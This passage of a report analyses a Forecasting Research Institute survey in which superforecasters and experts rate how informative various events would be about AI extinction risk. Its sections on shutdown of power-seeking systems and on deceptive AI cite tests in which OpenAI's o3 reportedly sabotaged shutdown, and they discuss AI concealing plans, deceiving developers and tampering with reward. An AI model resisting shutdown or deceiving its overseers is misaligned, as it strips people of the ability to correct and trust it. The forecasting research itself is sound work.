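These range in seriousness from seizing a weapons system, which would be a world crisis, to attempting to manipulate one person, which might get only a paragraph in a company's safety report. The cost threshold excludes little, since FRI cites an estimate that the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero already cost $35 million to train in 2017. The finished question also weakens the causal link in the prompt by requiring the developers to act after the behavior, but not necessarily because of it.

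The public version on Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* page also requires credible sources to report the attempt, and a few traders put the probability at 66% in May 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model already sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when told to allow them.

ZA50 resolves yes only if developers notice the behavior and object to it, so a no is hard to interpret. It resolves no if AI systems never seek power, but also if they do and nobody tries to turn them off, either because nobody notices or because the systems are too profitable. The experts apparently gave more weight to the reassuring interpretation, since their estimates would fall to about 0.6 times their current level if there were no such shutdown by 2050. Because the group thinks the event slightly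 more likely than not, this fall affects the score about as much as the rise after a yes.

### Two routes to a high score

CX50 and ZA50 have the two highest POM scores among the superforecasters' later nodes, but the ratings behind them are very different. The formula for the POM score has a simpler approximate form that makes the difference easier to see. It works when extinction is improbable and the node is a good deal likelier than extinction:

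POM ≈ D(a, P(c)) / [1 + ln(1 / P(U))], where a = P(c) × relative risk

D is the same divergence as before, calculated with natural logarithms. *a* is the share of the forecaster's extinction risk that lies in futures where the node happens. A node scores well if it happens in a much larger share of the futures that end in extinction than of all futures.

Consider two invented ratings from a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.25%:

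| | Like CX50 | Like ZA50 |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 6% | 38% |
| Relative risk | 6 | 1.6 |
| Share of extinction risk in futures where the node happens | 36% | 61% |
| P(U) after a yes | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| P(U) after a no | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| POM score | 5.7% | 1.5% |

A no would lower the forecaster's estimate by about a third for either node. The improbable node scores nearly four times as high because a yes would raise her estimate much more, even though she thinks the chance of a yes is only 6%, compared with more than one in three for the likelier node.

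The invented scores are close to the superforecasters' actual means, but the real ratings followed a less clear pattern. One rater accounts for most of CX50's score, whereas several found ZA50 moderately informative, which is why ZA50 won more of its comparisons than any other later node. ZA50's group score was nearly the same in the quick round (1.71%) as in the careful one (1.59%), although some individual ratings rose and others fell. ZA50 is the better choice for finding an event that most skeptical forecasters would learn something from, while CX50 is better for finding one that could greatly change somebody's view, if one rater's strong opinion is sufficient evidence.

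### Deceptive behavior by 2030 (ZD30)

The interviewee behind ZD30 imagined a deployed AI system doing something bad or deceptive, and a fault analysis then concluding that it wasn't a mistake. FRI wrote the question so that it could resolve yes in three ways. In the first, a system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend, and an official inquiry or the company's own analysis reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively toward its developers or deployers. In the second, the unintended action causes at least $10,000 in damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the system was hiding its plan from human observers or deceiving them about it. The third requires only that a top lab publicly report that one of its state-of-the-art systems engaged in deceptive behavior or something equivalent.

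The third route goes well beyond the prompt. It requires no damage and no fault analysis, and the deception could happen in a laboratory test before anyone outside the company had used the system. Even on the first route, deception can be passive and consist of concealment. FRI's one-line summary of ZD30 mentions "a costly incident", which understates how easily the question can resolve yes.

The two groups gave ZD30 similar scores, probably for different reasons. Most superforecasters seem to have thought a yes would matter little. Across the 2030 tree nodes, the middle half of their multipliers ran from 1 to 1.5, so a few large answers probably account for ZD30's average of 3.2. The experts thought the event 66% likely and would raise their estimates by only about a tenth if it happened. They already expected deceptive AI, so an incident that a lab could report from its own tests would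 mostly confirm their view. At that probability, a coherent forecaster could raise an estimate by a factor of at most about 1.5. The experts would have been more surprised if the deadline passed without such a report, and their average answers imply that this would lower their estimate by about a fifth.

### Do these nodes score well because they come too late?

One objection to ranking nodes by POM score is that an event can score highly just by being most of the way to extinction. Only the answer to the ultimate question would score 100%, but other events could come close. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 0.25% chance and considers an event that is certain to precede extinction and only twice as likely. That node would score about 80%, far above anything in the ranking. AI killing nine-tenths of humanity might be such an event, and it would be obviously alarming without a forecasting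 study. The POM score doesn't account for how much time remains after an event or whether anyone could still use the information.

CX50 is the node most vulnerable to this objection. By the time it resolves yes, more than a million people have died and the world has largely failed to respond, despite having up to two years to do so. A yes could still inform decisions about the following 50 years, but it can't help anyone prevent the first disaster. CX30 also involves harm to a large share of a country's population, though the harm need not be lethal. McCaslin and colleagues thought that the superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, which is roughly what we would expect if the objection is right. They also noted that the superforecasters disagreed about which harms would be the clearest signal.

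Still, the superforecasters would think humanity very likely to survive the century after either harm event. Even if their average extinction estimate of 0.25% rose by CX50's average factor of 23, it would be below 6%.

ZA50 and ZD30 are better evidence against the objection, because neither requires mass harm. A developer shutting down a system that opened a bank account could satisfy ZA50, and a lab reporting deception in a test could satisfy ZD30. The superforecasters still gave ZD30 three and a half times the score of the best platform question, and ZA50 more than five times. The experts gave ZA50 more than twice the score of CX30, the opposite of what we would expect if scores rose with closeness to catastrophe, although ZA50's later deadline may explain part of that difference. So an incident can be informative without causing mass harm. The objection keeps some force for the superforecasters,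 whose mean scores are higher for both harm nodes than for either ZA50 or ZD30, but those higher means depend heavily on single raters.

FRI's unrated questions would allow a more direct test. Besides the two nodes on repeated harm, interviewees proposed one that requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, together with pessimism about interpretability (PV50), and another that requires 10,000 deaths within a year (HN70). If the same forecasters rated a single incident at 100, 10,000 and a million deaths, with the same deadline and no condition about the response, their ratings would show how much of the score comes from scale alone. One interviewee suggested a milder possibility, that by 2030 ordinarily trained AI agents might commonly take small steps toward power or self-preservation, such as giving deceptive answers or interfering with their reward functions (HS30a). That would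 come much earlier than a million deaths, but FRI's writers never completed the question.

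## Capability and investment nodes

Both groups rated six questions that measure technical progress or revenue and don't require AI to cause harm. The superforecasters gave very low scores to all but two of them, revenue from deep learning and the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens. The experts ranked the six in a very different order.

| Question | Superforecasters: P(c) | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: POM | Experts: P(c) | Experts: relative risk | Experts: POM |
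|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (VL30) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (CQ30) | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet (STQ9) | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% | 57% | 0.8 | 0.15% |
| AI executives or very high research productivity (EX50) | 21% | 1.3 | 0.26% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.12% |
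| Human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 (STQ247) | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |

### Milestones that barely move the superforecasters

The parity question describes an exam in which three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers have two hours and choose questions that should favor the humans. All four candidates can use the internet, but none can consult other people, and a third party marks the answers blind. The machine must outscore at least two of the students. If nobody holds such an exam before 2040, the question has no answer.

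The Turing test question is about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, one machine and three humans, and then vote. The question resolves yes if the Long Now Foundation declares Kurzweil the winner before 2030.

Autonomous purchasing is a more commercial milestone. The interviewee imagined AI spending more than $1 million a year on things like flights or company inventory. The finished question resolves yes if any one of these happens by 2030:

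- a top executive of a goods-producing, retail or wholesale company with at least $500 million in annual revenue says that AI systems do at least 40% of its purchasing autonomously;
- the chief executives of S&P 500 companies report in a survey that AI does 10% of their purchasing, on average, without direct human involvement;
- products that make complex, novel purchases on their own earn $10 billion or have a million users.

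One executive's statement would therefore be enough. The superforecasters thought the event about as likely as several of the incident nodes, but it scored lowest of all the tree nodes and won only 3% of its comparisons.

EX50 is much more ambitious, and the interviewee called it "AGI-like". It can resolve yes if at least three current or former top executives of S&P 500 companies say that, for at least one such role at their company, AI autonomously does 90% of what a human executive did in 2022. It can also resolve yes if research productivity, defined as the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain divided by the effective number of researchers, rises above its 1930 level by 2050. FRI estimates that research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since 1930, so returning to that level would require a huge acceleration. Even a yes resolution would raise the superforecasters'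 estimates of extinction risk by only 30% on average.

The superforecasters also rated five other capability questions from forecasting platforms:

| Platform question | POM |
|---|---|
| Before 2060, human brain emulation is the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence (STQ196) | 0.23% |
| Before 2030, AI reads whole novels and answers difficult questions about them with 90% accuracy or better than humans do (STQ152) | 0.05% |
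| Before 2050, the robot soccer organization RoboCup says it has met its ultimate goal for robots playing against humans (STQ232) | 0.02% |
| In 2028, AI can generate a film comparable to a big-budget studio production from a prompt (STQ47) | 0.00% |
| By 2028, a large language model beats a chess grandmaster rated above 2,700 without outside help (STQ149) | 0.00% |

The film question had 1,023 traders on Manifold, the most of any question FRI took from that site, yet its score rounds to zero. People probably like forecasting it because they would enjoy such a film or fear for the film industry. The brain emulation question may have scored higher because it concerns how human-level AI arrives, and a forecaster might expect an emulated human to have roughly human motives.

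Milestones like parity scored low even though the superforecasters did not think them far-fetched; on average, they gave parity a 53% chance. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone that same chance and puts extinction at 0.25%. If the milestone would raise her extinction estimate by a tenth, it scores about 0.08%. If it would raise her estimate by half, it scores about 2.2%, which would be third in the superforecasters' ranking. So a likely milestone can score well, but only if the forecaster would revise her estimate much more than most superforecasters did.

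It is unclear why the superforecasters would revise so little. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that people skeptical of AI risk tend to see alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, as an ordinary technical problem that people will solve when they need to. Someone with this view has no particular reason to worry when AI beats graduate students on an exam. But this explains only half of the result. A skeptic who thought that extinction required very capable AI should be reassured if AI still lost to graduate students in 2040, and to be coherent she should then be more worried if it won. The superforecasters' average multiplier of 1.0 suggests that most of them did not connect exam performance to extinction risk in this way. They may have thought that 60 years was plenty of time for AI to catch up after 2040, or that AI could help somebody cause extinction without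 matching a physics student.

Rounding could also be part of the explanation, since a forecaster at 0.1% might consider 0.13% falsely precise and leave the estimate unchanged. But rounding would affect every node, and the same people revised their estimates for the nodes on pathogens and on the shutdown of a power-seeking AI system.

### What the experts learn from parity

Parity scored third-highest of the 13 questions the experts rated. Their average answers imply that an extinction estimate of 16.8% would rise to about 24% if a machine won the exam by 2040 and fall to about 7% if none did. About two-thirds of the information in those averages comes from the possibility that no machine wins, even though the experts thought that result less likely.

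One plausible reason is that the experts mostly worry about AI systems that outperform people and pursue their own aims. If AI still couldn't beat two out of three graduate students after another 17 years of work, such systems would probably be further away than the experts had thought, and people would have more time to make them safe.

The experts didn't find every capability milestone this informative. They gave the Turing test only 0.15%, and they would slightly lower their estimates if a machine passed it. The deadline may explain some of the difference, since a failure by 2030 would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the century than a failure by 2040. The tests also measure different abilities, and a machine could hold a convincing conversation without being much good at physics. But the difference might also come from who happened to answer, because only four experts rated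 parity and five rated the Turing test.

Autonomous purchasing came second among the experts' 2030 nodes, though only four experts rated it. It was a random pick from the bottom half of the quick round, so McCaslin and colleagues infer that many of the 2030 questions they had eliminated might have done better with these experts than the average question in the survey. The experts may have seen purchasing as evidence that companies were giving AI systems money and authority, which would matter more to someone worried about AI acting on its own.

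### Revenue growth as a signal

VL30 resolves yes if revenue from deep learning at least doubles over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to at least one of four market research firms. That requires growth of about 41% a year and at least an eightfold increase by 2029. Even if revenue grew tenfold by 2030, the question would resolve no if revenue failed to double in any one of the two-year periods.

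The superforecasters ranked this node second among those for 2030, ahead of the node on deceptive AI. They might have reasoned that sustained revenue shows how widely people use AI, how much the economy depends on it, and whether companies can afford to keep building larger systems. On this view, a chess victory or an AI-generated film is a weaker signal because a company could produce one as a demonstration.

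It's unclear how many of the superforecasters thought this way. In the quick round, all of their answers implied a score of zero. In the careful round, the node's POM-z score was −0.04, so the typical rater found it about as informative as the other nodes. One person could have produced nearly the whole result. Suppose one of the seven raters put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, thought the revenue growth was 4.5% likely, and would have multiplied the extinction estimate by 11.5 if it happened. That rater's score would be about 12%. If the other six would not have changed their estimates, the group's mean multiplier would be 2.5 and its mean score about 1.7%, almost exactly the published figures.

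The concerned experts gave the revenue growth only about half the probability that the superforecasters did, which is surprising because one might expect them to be more optimistic about AI's commercial success. They also gave it a modest multiplier, so the node ranked fourth of their seven for 2030.

### Pathogens and the route to extinction

The interviewee behind CQ30 imagined that creating an extinction-level virus was physically possible and that small actors had the technology to do it. FRI turned this into two conditions, judged by a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists. By 2030, at least 60% of the panel must agree that somebody could intentionally create a pathogen that threatens human extinction, either now or within 70 years. At least 30% must also agree that producing it within those 70 years would likely cost less than $5 million.

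Neither the prompt nor the finished question mentions AI. The question could resolve yes in 2030 even if nobody can make the pathogen until 2090. It measures what biologists believe about a future danger, so it is only loosely a capability node.

This was nonetheless the node that the superforecasters most agreed was informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that leaving out human motives may have helped. A question that required misuse of AI would be less likely to resolve yes, and forecasters would disagree about what it implied. A simpler explanation may also be that skeptics find a pandemic designed with AI's help easier to imagine than an AI takeover, and it would probably count as AI extinction. Whether such a pathogen is possible matters a great deal to someone who thinks AI extinction would most likely happen through one.

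The experts may have thought that an AI system trying to kill people would find another method if it couldn't use a pathogen, in which case biologists' opinions about viruses wouldn't change their estimates much. This would explain a low score, but not why the experts' average estimate would fall if the answer were yes. It might fall because cheap pathogens would allow people to cause extinction without AI, and those deaths would not count toward the ultimate question. A frightening report from biologists might also lead governments to control dangerous technology more tightly. Or the fall could be noise, since only five experts rated the node and the change was small.

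### Are capability signals overvalued?

McCaslin and colleagues write that if governments monitor the AI industry mainly by tracking new capabilities or investment, "such signals may be overvalued from an existential risk perspective." They base this on what they call the concerned experts' preference for direct indicators of alignment or harm. Fifteen of the 21 experts had named indicators of alignment in their interviews.

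The same interviews also support the opposite conclusion. Of the 75 resulting questions, FRI classified 44 as "acceleration" (AI capabilities and investment), 25 as alignment, and 25 as AI harms, with some questions in more than one category. The study's executive summary, repeated in FRI's forum post, also says the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities or alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. The experts' preference is hard to reconcile with citing them as evidence that capability signals are overvalued.

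The careful ratings are a better test. Excluding the pathogen node, which measures biology, the superforecasters' scores for the ten remaining capability and investment questions average 0.27%, or 0.11% without revenue growth. Their scores for the four incident nodes average 3.1%. Two of those incident scores depend heavily on single raters, but the other two average about 1.3%. The superforecasters' ratings therefore support FRI's claim well for milestones. Revenue growth is an exception, but the evidence for it is weak.

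The experts' ratings support the claim much less. The five capability and investment questions they rated average 1.4% and the three incident nodes average 1.7%, a difference too small to mean much with so few raters. Parity accounts for most of the 1.4%, which falls to 0.7% without it. The experts gave their two highest scores to nodes about alignment, but both nodes also include a condition about capability or spending. Their ratings could support tracking alignment alongside capabilities, but they don't show that governments should pay less attention to capabilities.

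The scores also don't measure how much news about capabilities would help regulators set safety rules, which is one of the main reasons to track capabilities. A regulator who learns that AI systems can do something new can require new safety tests before deployment, even if the news doesn't change her estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. She would want to know about specific dangerous abilities, which the survey's questions about chess, films and purchasing hardly cover.

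Some interviewees proposed capability nodes closer to what a regulator might need, but none was included in the careful survey. One was that by 2026 AI systems would help develop other AI systems or begin using AI tools to expand their own capabilities (NG26). FRI turned this into a question that resolves yes if two of three things happen: AI writes three published review articles, AI writes three commercial apps, or most leading mechanical engineers say they couldn't do their research without AI. None of these would show that AI was speeding up its own development, so even a careful rating of the question would have been weak evidence of how informative the interviewee's idea was.

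## Alignment and institutional nodes

The concerned experts gave their two highest scores to questions about whether researchers can align AI systems, while the superforecasters gave the same questions less than 1%. Questions about governments and other institutions scored poorly with both groups, but there were few of them, and most measured institutions only indirectly.

| Question | Superforecasters: P(c) | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: POM | Experts: P(c) | Experts: relative risk | Experts: POM |
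|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
| High AI investment, low safety indicators (VL70) | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| AI involvement in nuclear arms (HB30) | 18% | 1.5 | 0.68% | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| AI arms race without a dominant actor (NG30) | 39% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 38% | 1.1 | 0.37% |
| Failing social institutions (HS50) | 31% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 43% | 0.9 | 0.25% |

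### No aligned AGI by 2070 (CX70)

The interviewee's prompt was only five words long: "Aligned AGI does not exist". FRI's writers turned it into a question that resolves yes unless, by 2070, a single AI system meets all four of these criteria:

1. It answers at least 90% of questions correctly on a test of 57 subjects compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and at least 75% in every subject. The largest version of GPT-3 had managed 43.9%.
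2. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on its first attempt. In 2022 the AlphaCode system solved 9.66% with five attempts at each.
3. It does well on all the leading tests of alignment, in the judgment of a panel of experts.
4. Leading AI safety researchers believe that it is truly aligned and not just pretending. The median researcher must be at least 75% confident of this, and fewer than 10% of researchers may be less than 50% confident.

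The question resolves yes if any one criterion is not met. That would happen if nobody had built AGI, if somebody had built a dangerous one, or if a safe one existed but ten out of a hundred researchers still doubted its safety.

On average, the experts' answers imply that an extinction estimate of 16.8% would rise to about 25% without an aligned AGI by 2070 and fall to about 10% with one. Some of the six experts must have expected to learn much more than that. To give the node a score of 14.7%, an expert with the group's average P(U) and P(c) would have to move to about 31% without an aligned AGI and below 5% with one. That would place about 85% of the extinction risk in futures without an aligned AGI. McCaslin and colleagues report that no expert gave an extremely high multiplier, and the node won 95% of its comparisons, so its first place doesn't seem to depend on one unusual rating.

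Some of this connection follows from the definitions. If AI killed almost everyone in 2055, there would probably be no aligned AGI by 2070, so most futures that end in extinction before 2070 count as a yes for CX70. For an expert who expects any AI catastrophe to come early, CX70 partly restates the ultimate question.

### Why the superforecasters would worry less

CX70 is the only node that would lower the superforecasters' average estimate if it resolved yes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have thought a world without aligned AGI was more likely to have no AGI than to have only unaligned AGI. Someone can hold this view and still think unaligned AGI is more dangerous than aligned AGI, as in the example below, which uses invented numbers that reproduce each group's average answers on CX70.

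| State of the world in 2070 | Skeptic: chance | Skeptic: extinction risk | Expert: chance | Expert: extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 25% | 0.02% | 10% | 1% |
| AGI, but none that meets the alignment criteria | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 32% |
| Aligned AGI | 66% | 0.28% | 54% | 9.6% |

The skeptic thinks unaligned AGI is two and a half times as dangerous as aligned AGI. But she would take a yes on CX70 mostly as evidence that nobody had built AGI, so her estimate would drop from 0.25% to 0.2%. The expert puts much more weight on the middle row, so the same answer would raise her estimate by half.

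With these numbers, the skeptic's POM score for CX70 is below 0.2%, because good news about the absence of AGI and bad news about the failure of alignment largely cancel out for her in the yes-or-no version. If she could instead learn which of the three rows was true, her score would be about 4%, second in the superforecasters' ranking. The expert's score would rise from about 5% to 11%.

The finished question sets a low standard for AGI, which weakens this explanation. With 47 years to go, forecasters had little reason to doubt that some system would pass a subject test and a programming test. If they applied the criteria strictly, very few of the futures in which the question resolved yes would have lacked a capable enough system. The explanation works better if some of them answered the question's title rather than its criteria. The result may also come from only a couple of forecasters.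 Across the six later tree nodes, the middle half of the superforecasters' multipliers ran from 1 to 1.5, so multipliers below 1 were uncommon. If two forecasters cut their estimates to a fifth and six left theirs unchanged, the average multiplier would be 0.8.

McCaslin and colleagues write that superforecasters do not appear to place much value on alignment questions. CX70's low score is weak evidence for this, because a skeptic who cared about alignment but thought AGI might not arrive would also produce a low score. FRI also classed the deceptive AI warning shot (ZD30) as an alignment question, and the superforecasters gave it more than twice CX70's score. Any indifference was therefore to whether researchers would succeed rather than to evidence of misaligned behavior.

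### High investment, hard alignment and political inattention (VL70)

VL70 avoids CX70's ambiguity about whether powerful AI exists. The interviewee imagined a world where AI earned enormous revenue, alignment was a serious problem, and most economically useful systems would be dangerous. In that world, politicians would put competitiveness ahead of safety, and more than 20% of computing power would be outside the United States and Europe.

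The finished question starts from the moment when the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion in 2022 dollars. It resolves yes if both of these conditions hold within the next three years:

1. More than half of a panel strongly agrees that alignment appears difficult and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous. The 2022 leadership of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded FRI's study, nominates the panel.
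2. In no year do mentions of AI safety and alignment in the US Congress come within 20% of the number of mentions of Covid and the pandemic in 2021.

The writers replaced revenue with spending and left out the condition about international competition. They also set a very high standard for political attention by comparing mentions of AI safety with mentions of Covid in 2021, when the pandemic affected nearly everything Congress did. Lawmakers could hold regular hearings on AI, pass a strict safety law, and still mention AI safety far less often than they mentioned Covid. The second condition is therefore likely to hold in most futures, including some in which politicians take AI safety seriously.

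VL70 had the highest POM-z score among the superforecasters, so the typical superforecaster found it more informative than most other nodes, but none of them seems to have thought it would change their estimate much. Among the experts, VL70 had the second-highest mean POM score but a roughly average POM-z score (−0.05), so one or two of the five experts probably account for much of the high mean.

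The superforecasters also thought a yes was twice as likely as the experts did. They may have expected a panel nominated by a foundation concerned about AI to call alignment difficult regardless. That would also explain why a yes would raise their estimates by only 30% on average.

### An announced solution to alignment

Forecasters carefully rated only one question about an alignment breakthrough, STQ205, which came from the forecasting platforms. It resolves yes if, by June 30, 2027, OpenAI declares that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, or that it has very high confidence it has done so. The superforecasters gave this question a score of 0.28%, their highest for any platform question.

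NMorrison's *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (2023) opened on the day OpenAI published its goal of solving them. The community forecast on Metaculus was 1% in September 2025 and still 1% in June 2026, with 218 forecasters.

Improbable good news can rarely score well. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 0.25% chance and the announcement a 1% chance, and would take the announcement as proof that AI will never cause extinction. Her estimate can fall only to zero, so the question scores 0.14%. Equally improbable bad news could raise her estimate to 25% and score 68%. To match the superforecasters' top node, a breakthrough that eliminated the risk would need to be about 36% likely.

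This limits what we can infer from the low score about technical breakthroughs. It also suggests that at least one superforecaster thought the announcement likelier than 1%, or would have become more worried if OpenAI made it. The added worry would be reasonable, because a yes requires only a declaration from the company, without agreement from outside researchers, and a company that claimed to have solved superintelligence alignment might be about to build a superintelligence. McCaslin and colleagues tabulate the question's score but not whether a yes would make the forecasters more or less worried.

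### Questions about governments and other institutions

Of the institutional questions, the superforecasters scored AI involvement in nuclear arms (HB30) highest. The interviewee proposed that countries would make AI part of their nuclear launch process. The finished question resolves yes if any of these happens by 2030:

- an official of a nuclear power says that the country has put an AI system into its nuclear control system or launch protocol, or plans to;
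- a nuclear power has a malfunction or launch, and a current or former official blames an AI system that the government built or contracted;
- AI becomes a main worry among mainstream nuclear risk experts, and US government spending on AI reaches 0.1% of GDP.

HB30 combines a government decision with an obvious way for AI to kill many people, which might explain why it did better than the other institutional questions. But an official's statement of intent is enough to satisfy the first route, and a country that secretly handed control to AI would not satisfy it. The definition of extinction may also have limited the score, since a nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave far more than 5,000 survivors.

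The arms race node (NG30) was prompted by a scenario in which actors see AI as a winner-take-all contest and race each other, with nobody clearly ahead. The question resolves yes if either of two sets of conditions is met by 2030. In the first, the US and Chinese governments must each invest the equivalent of at least 0.5% of GDP in AI research over some two-year period, the relative frequency of joint AI publications must fall by half, and the smaller economy must be at least 70% as large as the larger one. In the second, private investment in AI must reach 0.5% of gross world product, and the second most valuable technology company must be worth at least 70% as much as the first.

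Two technology companies of similar value during an investment boom would qualify by the second route even if both were careful about safety. The average multipliers of 1.0 and 1.1 may therefore reflect forecasters' views of a competitive market more than their views of an arms race.

The node on failing institutions (HS50) is even less related to AI. The interviewee worried that the most talented people would stop doing socially useful work and that beneficial institutions would collapse. The question resolves yes if, by 2050, the share of income or wealth that the richest 1% of Americans give away falls at least 40% below its 2022 level. It also resolves yes if the United States or the European Union drops at least ten points on an index of perceived corruption, or if the share of countries or people under autocracy grows by at least 40%. A change in American tax law could conceivably satisfy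 the first condition. HS50 won none of its comparisons among the experts, but FRI had drawn it at random from the questions that did badly in the quick round, so nobody had picked it as a promising institutional signal.

The only rated question on regulation came from Metaculus and concerned legal limits on computing power in the United States before 2050 (STQ236). Any federal, state or local limit on the amount of hardware or computing capacity available to a person, project or company would count, but mandatory safety tests, licenses and liability rules would not. The superforecasters gave it 0.13%.

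Even a forecaster who thought such limits effective might not know whether to raise or lower her estimate if they passed. Limits could slow dangerous development, but Congress might pass them only after something had gone badly wrong. These two considerations can cancel out, producing a low score. The same uncertainty applies to a platform question on whether Americans will consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change by the end of 2028 (STQ19), which scored 0.12%. Public concern might lead to better policy, or it might be a reaction to frightening events.

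### When one question contains both kinds of condition

The ratings can't show whether forecasters learn more from technical developments or from how institutions respond to them, mainly because some of the highest-scoring nodes combine the two. VL70 requires both difficult alignment and political inattention. CX50, the superforecasters' top node, combines mass deaths caused by AI with an ineffectual response.

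Interviewees often made such combinations. McCaslin and colleagues list ten of the 25 alignment questions as having a distinctive pair of themes, and eight of those pairs are joined by "and". They think many of the most valuable questions probably combine conditions in this way, since weak signals can add up to a strong one. They also warn that you can't tell the value of a combination from separate ratings of its two conditions. The problem here is that you can't tell the value of either condition from a rating of the combination.

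In an invented example, a node resolves yes if alignment proves hard and governments neglect it. Three forecasters each estimate a 10% risk of extinction. They think the two conditions are independent and each 50% likely, so the node is 25% likely. The percentages below are their estimates of extinction risk under each of the four combinations of conditions.

| Combination (each 25% likely) | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
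|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, governments neglect it | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Alignment hard, governments act | 18% | 2% | 7.3% |
| Alignment easy, governments neglect it | 2% | 18% | 7.3% |
| Alignment easy, governments act | 2% | 2% | 7.3% |

Ana cares only about the technical condition, Ben only about the institutional one, and Cleo only about whether both hold. In FRI's main survey, all three would have entered 10% for P(U), 25% for P(c) and 18% for P(U\|c), so their POM scores for the node would be identical. Separate questions about each condition would give very different results.

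| What the forecaster learns | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both conditions hold (the joined node) | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Whether alignment is hard | 12.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Whether governments neglect it | 0% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| The answer to each condition | 12.4% | 12.4% | 3.3% |

Joining the conditions also loses information. For Ana, the technical question alone is nearly four times as informative as the joined one, because she can't tell from a "no" on the joined question whether alignment turned out to be easy or governments merely paid attention. Cleo is the only one for whom the joined question is more informative than either of its parts.

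To tell these forecasters apart, a survey would have to ask for the probability of each of the four combinations and the extinction risk in each. That takes seven independent numbers instead of three, and the probability-weighted average of the four risks must equal P(U). FRI later used this method with the superforecasters to study combinations of whole nodes, but it didn't divide VL70 or CX50 into their parts. For VL70, it would make sense to ask all four questions assuming that spending has reached $1 trillion, so that doubts about investment don't affect the comparison.

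Without such ratings, the best guess is that VL70's technical half accounts for most of its score among the experts. Its political condition is easy to satisfy, and forecasters learn little from a condition they are nearly sure will hold. But an expert would have thought the political half informative too if they expected alarming incidents to make AI safety as prominent in Congress as Covid had been.

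### What the low institutional scores can support

Among superforecasters, the alignment and institutional questions scored almost the same. CX70 and the OpenAI announcement average 0.33%, and the five institutional questions average 0.29%. The experts' scores differ greatly, with 14.71% for CX70 and less than 0.4% for each of the two purely institutional questions they rated, HS50 and NG30. But HS50 has little to do with AI, and two rival companies could satisfy NG30 without any government's involvement. Neither would help an expert judge whether governments can enforce safety rules, and the nodes more closely related to that subject were not in the careful survey.

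An important event can also score low if a forecaster is already nearly sure whether it will happen. Suppose an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 16.8% believes that strict international limits on AI would reduce it to 2%, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that governments will agree to them. She would have good reason to campaign for the limits, but a question on whether governments will adopt them would score 0.26% with her, almost exactly what the experts gave HS50.

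## Early nodes, late nodes and combinations of nodes

Among the concerned experts, the average later question scored about nine times as high as the average question with a 2030 deadline. McCaslin and colleagues think this difference is real (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were nearly the same.

| | Experts: to 2030 | Experts: after 2030 | Superforecasters: to 2030 | Superforecasters: after 2030 |
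|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average POM score | 0.63% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Average P(c) | 42% | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| Average relative risk | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The experts' averages include the two platform questions they rated, while the superforecasters' averages cover tree nodes only.

### Why the experts' later nodes scored higher

The experts thought the later events were hardly more likely than the early ones, so the difference in scores comes mainly from how much the answers would change their forecasts. A small increase in the factor by which a yes multiplies an expert's estimate of extinction risk can raise a node's score a lot. If an expert puts extinction at 16.8% and a node at 43%, the node would score about 0.7% with a factor of 1.2 and about 11% with a factor of 1.8.

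A later deadline can also raise a score by itself, because the event has more time to happen. Suppose the expert thinks an event is 15% likely by 2030 and 50% likely by 2050, and would multiply her estimate by 1.5 if it happened by either date. The 2030 question scores 0.9% and the 2050 question scores 5.8%, mostly because she would be much more reassured if the event hadn't happened by 2050 than if it hadn't happened by 2030. FRI's later nodes had about the same average probability as its earlier ones, so they didn't benefit from extra time in this way. They tended to describe bigger events. For example, a 2030 event might be AI doing 40% of a company's purchasing, while a 2050 event might be AI doing 90% of an executive's job.

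The two sets also cover different subjects. The two nodes with a 2070 deadline, on having no aligned AGI (CX70) and on high investment with poor safety indicators (VL70), account for nearly four-fifths of the experts' later total. Both concern whether alignment is going well, which no 2030 question in the survey covers. Without those two nodes, the experts' later average falls to 2.0%, still about three times the early average. McCaslin and colleagues found that the difference held when they removed any single question or expert, but removing one question still leaves at least one of the two alignment nodes.

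The 2030 node on deceptive AI (ZD30) and the 2050 node on developers shutting down a power-seeking system (ZA50) come closest to covering the same subject at different dates. The experts gave them 0.85% and 3.0%, respectively. To separate the effect of timing from that of subject, FRI would have to ask the same people about the same event with several deadlines.

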